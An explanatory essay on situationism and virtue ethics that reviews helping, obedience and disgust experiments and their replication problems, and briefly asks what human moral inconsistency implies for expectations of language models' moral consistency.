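# Situationism and Moral Consistency: What Human Behaviour Implies for the Standard Set for AI Models

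## What the dispute is about

Situationism is the view, drawn from social psychology, that minor features of a situation explain much of what people do when something moral is at stake, and that most people lack broad, dependable moral traits such as honesty or compassion.

Imagine two students with similar characters, both kind to their friends and patient with strangers. Each walks alone down an alley to give a talk in the next building and passes a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. One has time to spare and stops to ask whether he needs help. The other is late and keeps walking. Someone who saw only this would probably call the first student caring and the second callous, but that would be a mistake, because the two hardly differ except in how much time they have. Darley and Batson (1973) staged a similar situation with seminary students in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* and found that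 those in a hurry were more likely to pass by.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used results like this to argue against virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of ethics. Their critics dispute both the evidence and its relevance. More recently, researchers have begun to run comparable experiments on language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. This raises the question of how consistent anyone should expect a model's moral conduct to be if people's conduct is as inconsistent as situationists think.

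### Traits, stability and consistency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as a deep-seated disposition to notice, value, feel, choose and act in certain characteristic ways. People can easily behave honestly without having the virtue of honesty. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only for fear of getting caught, for example, does not have it. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason in itself, and the same outlook affects which friends she chooses and which stories she finds funny. So nobody can safely infer that a person is honest from one truthful act, or even several similar ones, without knowing the person's reasons.

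Reasons are hard to observe, though, and most of the empirical dispute is about behaviour. Doris supplied its two main terms in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. A trait has *stability* if a person reliably acts on it whenever similar situations call for it. It has *consistency* (psychologists usually write "cross-situational consistency") if the person reliably acts on it across many different situations that call for it, including ones that make the behaviour difficult.

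If a student does not cheat in any of her chemistry exams, her conduct is stable. If she also returns the extra change a cashier gives her, files truthful expense claims and admits to a friend that she broke the lamp she borrowed, her conduct is consistent across situations as well. Honesty this broad is a *global trait*, while honesty only in exams is a *local trait*. Doris accepts that people have local traits, but suspects they are so narrow that a person might always help in one situation and never in another that looks almost the same.

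The reviewer of *Lack of Character* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out that consistency implies stability but not the other way round. Evidence that people behave the same way in exam after exam therefore doesn't count against situationism, because situationists already accept that they do.

For Doris, a person with a trait need only act in line with it with a probability "markedly above chance", so an occasional lie does not disprove honesty. Honest acts are more informative in situations where a good many people fail. Almost everyone pays for their shopping when a guard is watching, so paying then reveals little about anyone. Doris concedes that "markedly above chance" is imprecise and that the right threshold may differ from trait to trait (people may expect more reliability of loyalty than of compassion). But Doris argues that, for important traits, people expect far more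 consistency than systematic observation justifies.

Consistency is also different from goodness. Doris gives the example of a Nazi whom nobody can bribe into sparing Jews. He acts consistently on monstrous principles. Demanding consistent conduct from a person or a machine therefore secures good conduct only if the values behind it are good.

### Why conduct varies

Some variation in behaviour is a justified response to morally relevant differences. If the second student had walked on because a paramedic was already kneeling beside the man, she would have behaved differently from the first student, but no one would think less of her character. Virtue requires this sort of variation. A person who told every truth to everyone would behave more uniformly than an honest person with tact, but would not behave better. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar, whose reply to the situationists appears in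 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), describes virtues as dispositions to respond appropriately to one's situation. Responding appropriately takes what Aristotelians call practical wisdom, which includes the ability to see which features of a situation matter morally.

Other variation is a response to a morally irrelevant factor, a feature of the situation that gives no reason to act one way or the other, such as a smell or a found coin. Wording can also be such a factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. Most people chose the certain outcome when it was worded as "200 people will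 be saved", but most chose the gamble when the certain outcome was worded as "400 people will die". Both wordings describe the same result, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths.

The rest is random variation. The same person acts differently in the same situation because her attention wandered, or because she found the choice so evenly balanced that it could have gone either way. Random variation does not follow any feature of the situation, so nobody can produce it by changing the situation, such as by planting a coin.

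Researchers can separate random variation from the effect of an irrelevant factor by experiment. They repeat the situation unchanged to see how much behaviour varies, then test whether adding the factor changes it further. But no experiment can settle whether a factor is morally relevant. That takes moral argument, and the opening case shows that people who agree on every observed fact can still classify the student's behaviour differently. Being late is a reason to hurry, and it might be decisive for a surgeon on the way to an operation, but it looks weak for a student about to give a short talk when a man nearby may be ill. A defender of the student can say that she gave weight to a real obligation to the people waiting. A situationist will answer that a compassionate person would have given it less.

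### Reading the numbers

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) begins with an experiment in which the psychologists Isen and Levin left a dime in the return slot of a public telephone for some callers and not for others. An assistant then dropped a folder of papers in each caller's path. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 (88%) helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 (4%) who found none, a difference of about 84 percentage points. Each caller was in only one of the two conditions, so the experiment did not directly show anyone behaving both ways. But if those rates held for callers in general, at least about 84% of them would act differently depending on whether they found a dime.

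A correlation, written *r*, measures how well one quantity predicts another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 or −1 (perfectly). Among American adults, height and weight correlate at about .44, according to Funder and Ozer (2019) in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel said that measured traits correlate with behaviour at about .30 at most. He belittled this figure by squaring it to get .09, which meant that traits "explain" only 9% of the variance. Funder and Ozer regard the squared figure as actively misleading, and a simple example supports them. If 100 of 200 people have a trait and 100 of the 200 help, a correlation of .30 means that 65 of the people with the trait help, compared with 35 of those without it.

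When the outcome is an amount rather than a yes or no, researchers often report a standardized effect size, usually Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If unhurried people give $6 to a charity on average, hurried people give $4, and donations typically differ from their group's average by about $4, then *d* is 0.5. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare experiments that measured different things.

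By convention, psychologists call a result statistically significant when data at least as extreme would turn up less than one time in twenty if the factor made no difference. Significance depends on sample size as well as effect size, so a tiny effect can be significant in a huge sample and a large one can be nonsignificant in a small sample. Funder and Ozer calculate that a study needs about 1,500 participants for a correlation of .05 to be significant. They think effects of that size can still matter, since a slight influence can add up over hundreds of occasions. They are more suspicious of very large effects, and think a reported correlation of .40 or more in psychology is likely to be a gross overestimate. The results of the telephone experiment, which had 41 callers, correspond to a correlation of about .85.

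Researchers can test such suspicions by replication, which means repeating a study, usually with more participants, to see whether the result recurs. The US National Academies define replicability as consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers held up by the usual test, which requires a statistically significant result in the original direction, and the median correlation fell from .25 to .10. The best-known experiments on helping are decades older than that sample, so the 49% figure doesn't show whether they would replicate, but it is a fair guide to how much to trust a single unrepeated study. A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, because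 the second team may have missed a real effect or changed something that mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral character reports trouble replicating the dime result, though many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern.

### The question about language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it written by people. Post-training, which the International AI Safety Report (2026) describes as the techniques developers apply after the initial training, then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including any standing instructions from the developer. Its role is roughly that of the situation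 a person is in. The model usually picks among likely fragments partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers can often read the probabilities directly, which makes random variation much easier to measure in a model than in a person.

It is unsettled whether a model has anything like a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, it makes some sense to ask whether the Assistant's traits are global or local. Anthropic, the AI company that employs them, is confident that their account describes an important part of how current assistants work, but is less sure that it is complete or that it will still fit models with longer and more intensive post-training.

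Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) make the link to situationism explicit in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*. They observe that many tests of models' moral views assume a model has fairly stable moral preferences, while psychologists have long reported that people's moral judgements shift with irrelevant features of their surroundings. Critics fault models when their moral answers vary, yet models learn from text written by people whose conduct also varies with the situation. The resemblance alone does not show that models inherited this inconsistency from people, since a model's answers might shift because of how it processes text, for reasons unrelated to human behaviour. Even proof that they inherited it would not settle whether the criticism is fair.

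It also depends on what the critics think should stay constant. Consistency of judgement means reaching the same moral verdict on cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way. Consistency of conduct means acting alike in such cases. Agreement between judgement and conduct is a separate property, and researchers call its absence in a model a value-action gap. A man who condemns tax evasion every year and evades tax every year is consistent in both judgement and conduct, but his conduct does not agree with his judgement. If a woman's standards and behaviour both slacken whenever she is in a bad mood, her judgement and conduct agree, but neither is consistent.

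Experiments on models do not always separate judgement from conduct. Shaw and Hahn's team had models judge other people's behaviour in some tests and choose between two actions in others, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Choosing is closer to conduct, but the model is still only picking option A or B in a written story. Personality researchers face the same difficulty with questionnaires. In *Character and Consistency*, Doris cites a review which found that people's reports of their traits often correlate barely, or not at all, with how they behave.

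## Staged experiments on helping and obedience

In the experiments that situationists cite most often, researchers stage an incident, such as an actor groaning in a doorway, instead of relying on questionnaires. They change one feature of the scene for some participants and record who helps. This gives them direct evidence about conduct, but it is slow because each person has to come across the incident alone and without suspecting anything. Some of the most famous experiments had only a few dozen participants.

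### The seminary students

Darley and Batson took the idea for their experiment from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which robbers leave a man half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite (a temple official) pass him by, but a Samaritan, a religious outcast in their eyes, stops to look after him. Darley and Batson reasoned that the priest and the Levite were probably thinking about religion and, as prominent men, probably had appointments to keep. They therefore tested whether thinking about a religious example makes people more helpful, and whether being in a hurry makes them less helpful.

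At Princeton Theological Seminary, 67 students filled in questionnaires about their religious outlook. Darley and Batson could reach 47 of them by telephone for a second session, in December 1970. They analysed the results for 40, excluding four students who had become suspicious and three for whom the procedure had gone wrong.

Each student read a short passage and prepared a talk about it. Nineteen read the parable, and the other 21 read about jobs that suit seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to the next building to record the talk. He told some that they had a few minutes to spare, some that the people there were ready for them, and others that they were already late.

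In the alley between the buildings an actor sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, and he coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. He did not know which talk the student was going to give or how much of a hurry he was in. If the student stopped, the actor said that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and would be all right after a rest. He then scored the student's behaviour on a six-point scale:

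- 0: did not notice that the man might need help
- 1: noticed, but offered no help
- 2: did not stop, but helped indirectly, for example by telling an assistant about the man
- 3: stopped and asked whether he needed help
- 4: insisted on taking him inside, then left him there
- 5: refused to leave him, or insisted on taking him somewhere else, such as the infirmary

Darley and Batson counted a score of 2 or more as help. By that measure, 63% of the students with time to spare helped, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. Of the students going to talk about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those going to talk about jobs. Only the effect of hurry was statistically significant. Darley and Batson also report that, on several occasions, a student on his way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

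In interviews afterwards, almost all the late students recalled the man as someone who might have needed help, but some said that this had not occurred to them as they passed. Darley and Batson suggest that hurry had narrowed these students' attention, so that they never saw a moral decision to make. Other students seemed to have decided not to stop, and they arrived looking anxious. They were hurrying because the experimenter was counting on them, so stopping to help the man meant letting the experimenter down. Darley and Batson did not conclude that the late students were callous.

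Whether hurry was a morally irrelevant factor depends on which explanation is right. A student who knowingly put the experimenter first had a reason for walking on, though perhaps a weak one, whereas a student who failed to take in what he was seeing did not act on any reason. Batson and another group of colleagues tested the first explanation in 1978 with 40 students at the University of Kansas. They varied how late the students were and how much the experimenter supposedly needed them. Students who were late and believed that the experimenter was depending on them were the least likely to stop, which suggests that conflicting obligations were at least part of the reason students walked on.

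The questionnaires about religion did not predict who would stop. Among the 16 students who did help, those who treated religion as a continuing search for meaning tended to offer more tentative help. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to press on with a plan, such as taking the man for coffee, after he had said he was fine. Darley and Batson concluded that personality may influence how people help more than whether they do. But they based this on correlations among 16 people, which they examined after their original prediction had failed.

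### How much forty students can show

The percentages in this experiment come from very small groups, which were uneven because a randomisation error put too many students in the middle condition. The table gives the counts implied by the percentages, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate of helping.

| Group | Helped | Range that fits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spare | 5 of 8 (63%) | 31% to 86% |
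| On time | 10 of 22 (45%) | 27% to 65% |
| Late | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2% to 40% |
| Talk on the parable | 10 of 19 (53%) | 32% to 73% |
| Talk on jobs | 6 of 21 (29%) | 14% to 50% |

Hurry probably did make the students less helpful, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The helping rate was about 53 percentage points higher among students with time to spare than among late ones, and the data fit a true difference of anywhere from about 8 to 78 points. The result is also fragile. If hurry had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the late students and everyone else would occur about 3% of the time. If one more late student had helped, that figure would have been about 15%, which is not significant. However, Darley and Batson also found a significant effect of hurry on the six-point scores, which contain more information than a count of helpers.

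The claim that the parable made no difference is much weaker. Students who had just read it were almost twice as likely to help as those who had not. With groups this small, the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 6 percentage points less helping to about 49 points more. Darley and Batson acknowledge that the difference was in the direction expected if the parable encouraged helping. But they also write that thinking about the Good Samaritan "did not increase helping behavior", which is the version most people remember.

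The psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975. He reanalysed the results with Bayesian statistics, which measure how far data should shift confidence between competing hypotheses, and argued that the results favoured the view that the parable does increase helping. A much later essay, *Good Samaritans in experiments*, similarly argues that Darley and Batson treated a failure to find a significant effect as confirmation that there was none.

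There is too little data to say that the parable worked on students who had time to act on it. Among students with time to spare, the average score was 3.8 for those with the parable and 1.7 for those with the other passage, but the published averages imply that this comparison was between five students and three. Among late students, both averages were low. The published averages also imply that only four students were both late and on their way to talk about the parable, and a well-known irony in the psychology of helping rests on those four.

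Retellings often make the experiment look stronger or simpler than it was. Stanford SPARQ's *Take Time to Be a Good Samaritan*, a summary for a general audience, says that all 67 students delivered a sermon on the parable. If that had happened, the experiment could not have tested whether the topic affected helping.

Few people have tried to repeat Darley and Batson's experiment. *Studies published in the 1970s*, part of the replication atlas kept by the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), lists 64 studies but not this one, although the atlas is incomplete. *The Good Samaritan Parable Revisited*, which reports a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic, describes the experiment as apparently the only study to stage the parable's situation. That overlooks the Kansas experiment, but two experiments in half a century, both involving the same psychologist, are still little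 evidence.

*Who helps the samaritan?* (2015) tested the effect of such a reading in a different setting. Christian undergraduates read benevolent verses presented as coming from the Bible, benevolent verses presented as the words of American statesmen, or quotations unrelated to benevolence. Each then saw someone drop some envelopes. When the person was not wearing a hijab, the reading made no difference to how often students helped. When she was, students who had read the unrelated quotations were significantly less likely to help than the others. A reminder of benevolence may therefore matter mainly when people would otherwise hold back. The study only weakly supports the idea that the parable could have mattered in the original experiment, because the people, the reading and the kind of help were all different.

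### Coins, noise and smells

In Isen and Levin's telephone experiment, 88% of callers who found a dime helped a stranger, compared with 4% of the rest. Philosophers made so much of this result because finding a coin is no reason to help someone, whereas being late is at least some reason to keep walking. The experiment seemed to show that a trivial piece of luck could turn almost anyone from unhelpful to helpful.

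This result has not held up well. Blevins and Murphy looked for it at telephone booths in 1974 and found no relation between finding a dime and helping. In a follow-up by the original experimenters, callers who found a dime were more likely to post a letter that somebody had apparently forgotten to post. But when Weyant and Clark (1976) repeated the follow-up in *Dimes and Helping*, finding a dime did not make people more likely to post the letter. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* records this as a failed replication. It counts directly against only the follow-up, but the experiment with the papers depends on the same idea about mood.

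Just 4% of callers who found no coin helped, which is also surprisingly low. Picking up papers someone has dropped in front of you is a small favour, and people in other helping experiments did more than that without any encouragement. The comparison group had only 25 people, so some of the large gap may have come from an unusually unhelpful set of callers.

Other studies suggest that mood may still have a weaker effect, but that evidence is mixed too. In *Traits, Situational Factors, and Their Interactions as Explanations of Helping Behavior*, Lefevor and Fowers (2016) gave people false results on a bogus intelligence test to put them in a good, neutral or bad mood, then counted how many spilled pencils they helped to pick up. The feedback made no significant difference. People who scored higher on a measure of kindness did pick up more, which is evidence against the view that traits predict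 nothing. However, the study tested only one situation, so people who helped in it might not have helped elsewhere.

In 1997 the psychologist Robert Baron reported that shoppers in malls were more willing to do a stranger a small favour near pleasant smells, such as those from a bakery, than in areas without them. A common explanation, which an article in Merion West presents as speculative, is that the smell puts shoppers in a good mood, and they help because helping keeps them in it. Another possibility is that the two groups differed to begin with, since shoppers chose where to walk and those strolling past a bakery may have had more time than those elsewhere.

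Noise seems to affect helping in another way, by making people less responsive to signs of need. In 1975 Mathews and Cannon had a man drop some books while getting out of a car, sometimes with a cast on his arm and sometimes without one. When the street was quiet, 80% of passers-by helped him when he wore the cast and 20% when he didn't. When a lawnmower was running nearby, the figures were 15% and 10%, so the noise reduced the difference the cast made from 60 percentage points to 5.

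This pattern fits Darley and Batson's suggestion about attention. People under a lot of stimulation may not notice the cast, or may not work out that the man cannot easily pick up his own books. They might also want to get away from the lawnmower, but that alone would not explain why the cast stopped mattering. If attention is the explanation, the passers-by may have cared as much about injured people as anyone does, but the noise kept that concern from affecting what they did.

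Recent experiments also find that surroundings affect helping. In *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments*, people watching a film had repeated opportunities to benefit themselves or someone else. They were more willing to help in the environment with poorer opportunities, and the quality of the opportunities affected their choices for others more than their choices for themselves. The effect recurred in a second sample of 219 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. This evidence is much better than the telephone experiment's, but the finding is less strange, because taking a good opportunity means giving up less when few others are available, which can be a sensible reason to act differently. An effect of the environment supports situationism only to the extent that the environment gave people no such reason.

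### Helping when other people are present

Research on bystanders began after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. A newspaper reported that 38 people had seen or heard the killing and had done nothing. The report was wrong, but it prompted the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (who also worked on the seminary experiment) to study why witnesses fail to act. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* challenges the story of the 38 witnesses but keeps it separate from the experiments it inspired, which have to be judged on their own results.

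In the best known of them, which Latané and Judith Rodin published in 1969, people filling in forms heard what sounded like a bookcase falling on a woman in the next room, followed by her scream and cries of pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 70% of people who were alone went to help, compared with 7% of those sitting beside a stranger who was working for the experimenters and ignored the noise.

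A passive companion might have this effect for several reasons. The companion's calm suggests that nothing serious has happened. Someone who isn't alone can also leave it to the other person to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver put more weight on embarrassment, since a person who jumps up while another sits quietly risks looking foolish. All three explanations are consistent with people caring about the woman, but only the first gives them much of an excuse, because another person's reaction can be evidence about whether there is an emergency.

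Latané and Rodin also tested pairs of strangers in which neither person was working for them. If each stranger had been as likely to help as someone alone, neither would have helped in 9% of pairs (0.3 × 0.3), and at least one would have helped in the other 91%. In fact, someone helped in only 40% of pairs, so the woman was less likely to get help when two strangers could hear her than when one person could.

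Later research supports the basic finding, though not an effect of this size. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 on a scale very close to Cohen's *d*. If half of all people would help when alone, that means roughly 35% would help with others present. The fall from 70% to 7% is an effect about five times as large. Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. One plausible reason is that danger makes the need for help obvious, so other people's inaction is less reassuring.

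Recordings of real incidents at first seem to contradict this research. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 surveillance videos of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

But this is the proportion of incidents in which *somebody* helped, and the laboratory experiments usually measure how likely *each person* is to help. The two can be very different. If each of *n* bystanders has the same probability *p* of helping, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them helps is

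1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of 16 bystanders has only a 14% chance of helping, at least one will help about 91% of the time. The crowds in the videos averaged 16.29 bystanders, of whom 3.76, a little under a quarter, intervened. So in a typical incident, the victim got help even though most of the people present did nothing.

By the same arithmetic, a bystander effect can exist without leaving victims any worse off. Suppose a person alone would help half the time, and each person in a group of five would help only 20% of the time. Each individual is then much less likely to act, but the chance that somebody does rises from 50% to 67%. In the experiment with the scream, individual helping fell too steeply for this to happen. In the videos, Philpot's team found that someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

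Real crowds do not behave exactly like the formula, because people influence one another. If each bystander in a crowd of 16 had acted independently with a 23% chance of helping, somebody would have helped in more than 98% of incidents. Passivity can spread through a crowd, but one person's first step can also bring in others. Bergstrom (2017), in *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho*, studies a related problem in which a traveller is stranded on a road with passing traffic. A driver who wants the traveller rescued might still prefer to leave it to the next driver.

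The videos also have limits. The people in them could see each other and what was wrong, whereas the laboratory participants heard an accident through a wall. The researchers also counted mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as intervention. And a recording of a crowd cannot show what each member would have done alone, a comparison that experiments provide. Still, anyone who learned about bystanders only from the Genovese story would badly underestimate how often victims get help.

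### Obedience to an experimenter

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale on a different failure, doing serious harm on request. A volunteer believed he was helping with a study of learning. He read questions to a man in the next room, and an experimenter told him to give the man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and increasing the voltage each time, up to 450. The man was an actor and received no shocks.

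Most philosophers refer to the fifth experiment in the series. By 270 volts the actor was screaming and demanding to get out, and later he became desperate. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 80% of the 40 volunteers reached at least 270 volts and 65% continued to the last switch.

Milgram ran many variations, and obedience differed sharply between them. In one series, 62.5% of volunteers went to the end if they could only hear the man, 40% if he was in the same room, and 30% if they had to hold his hand down on a metal plate. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth went to the end. When two other supposed volunteers refused to continue, only 10% did. When two experimenters gave conflicting orders at 150 volts, the volunteers stopped there or one step later.

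Some of these changes gave the volunteers a reason to behave differently. If one scientist says that the shocks must stop, that is evidence about whether they are safe and necessary. The man's distance is a better example of a morally irrelevant factor, because a given shock hurts him just as much when he is behind a wall. Distance also made a large difference, though nearly a third of volunteers continued to the end even when his hand was on the plate.

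The main obedience experiment is harder to call a demonstration that minor features of a situation control people. The volunteers were under considerable pressure, because an official-looking scientist at a respected university stood behind them and insisted that they go on. The result is still disturbing because they could have walked out at any time, and the pressure was so small in relation to the harm they thought they were doing.

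Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the whole experiment, but parts of it do replicate. In a 2009 study, Jerry Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts, where the actor first demands to be released. He found that 70% were ready to go past that point, compared with 33 of the 40 volunteers (82.5%) who did so in Milgram's fifth experiment. Of those 33, 26 went on to 450 volts. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten of the switches they were asked to press. Both results suggest that people are still quite willing to obey the early orders, but neither shows how many would continue through the screams to 450 volts.

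Milgram's archive gives more reason to doubt the 65% figure. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to recordings of the sessions and found that the experimenter often went beyond his script, arguing with volunteers who had already tried to stop. Some volunteers also suspected that the shocks were fake. In 2020 Perry and colleagues published an analysis that one of Milgram's assistants had made but never released. In 18 of 23 variations, the volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. The 65% figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger because a scientist told them to. But disbelief cannot account for all of the obedience, since some volunteers who fully believed in the shocks also obeyed, and it does not obviously explain why obedience varied so much with distance.

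The Stanford prison study of 1971 once featured alongside Milgram's work in this debate. Philip Zimbardo's team assigned student volunteers to act as guards or prisoners and reported that the guards became cruel of their own accord. Researchers now largely discount the study because recordings show that Zimbardo's staff encouraged guards to be harsh, and there was no comparison group to separate the effect of the role from the effect of that encouragement.

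### From group averages to individuals

Combining many experiments is one way to get past the weaknesses of single ones. In *Making Psychological Research Safe for Research on Virtues* (2012), Fowers, Lefevor and colleagues announced a plan to do this for research on helping. They promised in the subtitle to debunk the idea that situations determine ethical decisions, so they had a conclusion in mind before they began. The meta-analysis, published in 2017, covered 286 effects from 46,705 participants. It included only experiments that compared a manipulated situation with an unmanipulated one and measured whether adults actually helped.

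The team found that people helped more often in conditions designed to encourage helping than in conditions designed to discourage it. But helping was still common in the discouraging conditions and far from universal in the encouraging ones. The team concluded that situations cannot explain all helping, and that people may differ in how they respond to them.

That conclusion is right, but it refutes only an extreme form of situationism. Doris can accept that some people help when the situation discourages it. The remaining variation also doesn't have to come from character. One person may have had a headache and another may have had a better view of the dropped papers, and an experiment that measures neither will leave their effects unexplained. The meta-analysis is still strong evidence against the view, suggested by the telephone experiment, that almost everybody helps after a small piece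 of good luck and almost nobody helps otherwise.

Even if all these experiments had been large and well run, they would not show how consistent each person is. Suppose that 40% of people help in an ordinary mood and 60% in a good one. A good mood might raise everyone's chance of helping from 40% to 60%. Or 40% of people might always help, another 40% never help, and the remaining 20% help only when in a good mood. An experiment that observes each person once would produce the same results in both cases. *Character and Situation* (2017) makes this objection to the studies of mood and helping, and argues that researchers need to observe the same person repeatedly before drawing conclusions about that person's character.

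The size of an effect sets a minimum for the share of people swayed by the situation. That minimum was 84% in the telephone results, but it is much lower for the average bystander effect. When helping falls from 50% to 35%, at least 15% of people must be responding to the presence of others. The other 85% might behave the same way in both conditions, or their changes might cancel out in the average. As the estimated effects have shrunk, these experiments have become weaker evidence that most people's conduct depends on trivial features of their surroundings, but they have not become evidence that most people are consistent.

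## Experiments on mood, disgust and cleanliness in moral judgement

Experiments on helping measure what people do, but a person who hurries past a sick man may still believe that people ought to stop for the sick. To test whether small features of a situation also change what people think is right, psychologists give people a feeling unrelated to morality, such as disgust at a smell, and then ask them how wrong various acts are.

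Psychologists call an emotion incidental when its cause is unrelated to the question people are answering. If people in a bad-smelling room condemn a shoplifter more than people in clean air do, a morally irrelevant factor has changed their verdict. *Scents of right and wrong* describes one common explanation, that people can mistake a feeling with an unclear source for a reaction to whatever they are evaluating. Someone who feels queasy while reading about shoplifting may take the queasiness as a sign that shoplifting is especially bad.

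### Smells, dirty desks and a bitter drink

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) reported four experiments on disgust and moral judgement in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*. In the first, people filled in a questionnaire near a bin that the experimenters had either left clean or treated with a little or a lot of novelty "fart spray". The people near the smell judged the acts in the questionnaire more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), who collected figures from 50 such studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, reported an effect of *d* = 0.75 for this experiment, with 120 participants.

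The other three experiments used a filthy desk (43 people), a written memory of something disgusting (69 people) and a film scene in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet (133 people). Across all participants the effects were only 0.13, 0.04 and 0.27. Schnall's team found clear effects only among people who said they paid close attention to their bodily sensations. That might be a real difference between people, but testing subgroups also gives researchers more chances to find an effect by luck.

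The most dramatic result came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz in 2011. They gave 57 people a drink of water, sweet fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive aid that most people find disgusting. The participants then rated six acts, including shoplifting, taking bribes, eating one's own dead dog and having sex with a second cousin. Those who drank the bitters rated the acts much more harshly, with an effect size of 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch.

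A pilot study by Schnall's team is hard to reconcile with this. Participants put an arm into a disgusting goo, and their moral judgements did not change. The team suggested that the goo was such an obvious source of disgust that people discounted the feeling. Landy and Goodwin objected that researchers could explain away almost any null result in this way unless the theory specified in advance how much disgust is too much. A mouthful of bitters is also a very obvious source of disgust, yet it produced one of the largest effects on record.

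### How small experiments exaggerate

Small experiments can produce large effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish them when they do. Suppose a smell makes moral judgements slightly harsher, with a true effect of 0.2, and 1,000 teams each test it on 40 people, half of them near the smell. Replication Index's *Dr. Schnall's R-Index* (2014) calculates that a study of that size has only a 9% chance of a statistically significant result. So about 90 of the 1,000 teams will get one.

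With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, so all 90 of those teams will report an effect at least three times too large. The significant results in the expected direction will average nearly 0.8. If journals publish those 90 results and the other 910 teams don't publish theirs, a reader will find dozens of studies that agree on a large effect, even if nobody cheated. This is publication bias. It can even make an effect appear where there is none, because if the smell made no difference at all, about 25 of the 1,000 teams would still get a significant result in the expected direction.

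Flexible analysis makes this worse, because each comparison is another chance to find a striking result. A team with six moral stories can look at each story separately as well as at the average, and can then divide people by politics or bodily awareness.

### The bitter drink, repeated

*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 attempts to repeat the bitter drink experiment at eight universities, with 1,137 participants. The labs registered their plans before collecting data and used the original six stories. The bitter drink disgusted people as intended. They rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust and rated the water 1.4.

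On a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink, a fruit punch. Individual ratings in most of the labs had a spread of roughly 14 points, so an effect as large as the original would have produced a gap of about 15 points between bitters and water. The actual gap was less than 2 points, and people who drank the fruit punch judged slightly more harshly than people who drank the bitters.

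The results do contain a hint of an effect. When Ghelfi's team adjusted for differences between the labs and for politics, participants who drank the bitters judged about 3 points more harshly than those who drank water, a statistically significant difference. Many participants had also partly guessed the hypothesis, and among those who had not, the gap was 4.5 points. But even in that group, people who drank the punch judged as harshly as those who drank the bitters, so disgust is a poor explanation. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might have a slight influence. Flavour would still be a morally irrelevant factor, though it would be a weak basis for a theory of morality.

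Eskine's team had also reported that the effect was significant among the 19 conservatives but not among the 25 liberals. Ghelfi's team found no sign that conservatives were more susceptible, although their sample also included relatively few conservatives.

### Fifty studies of disgust

Landy and Goodwin combined published and unpublished experiments in which people felt incidental disgust before or during a moral judgement. The average effect was 0.11, which would be about 1.5 points on the scale from the drink experiment. It was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03, effectively zero, in the unpublished ones.

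Landy and Goodwin also looked for signs of publication bias. If a set of studies is complete, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average effect. Among the published studies, too many of the small ones were far above it. They used a standard procedure to estimate how many studies were missing from below the average and fill them in. This added 10 studies, and the average fell to −0.01.

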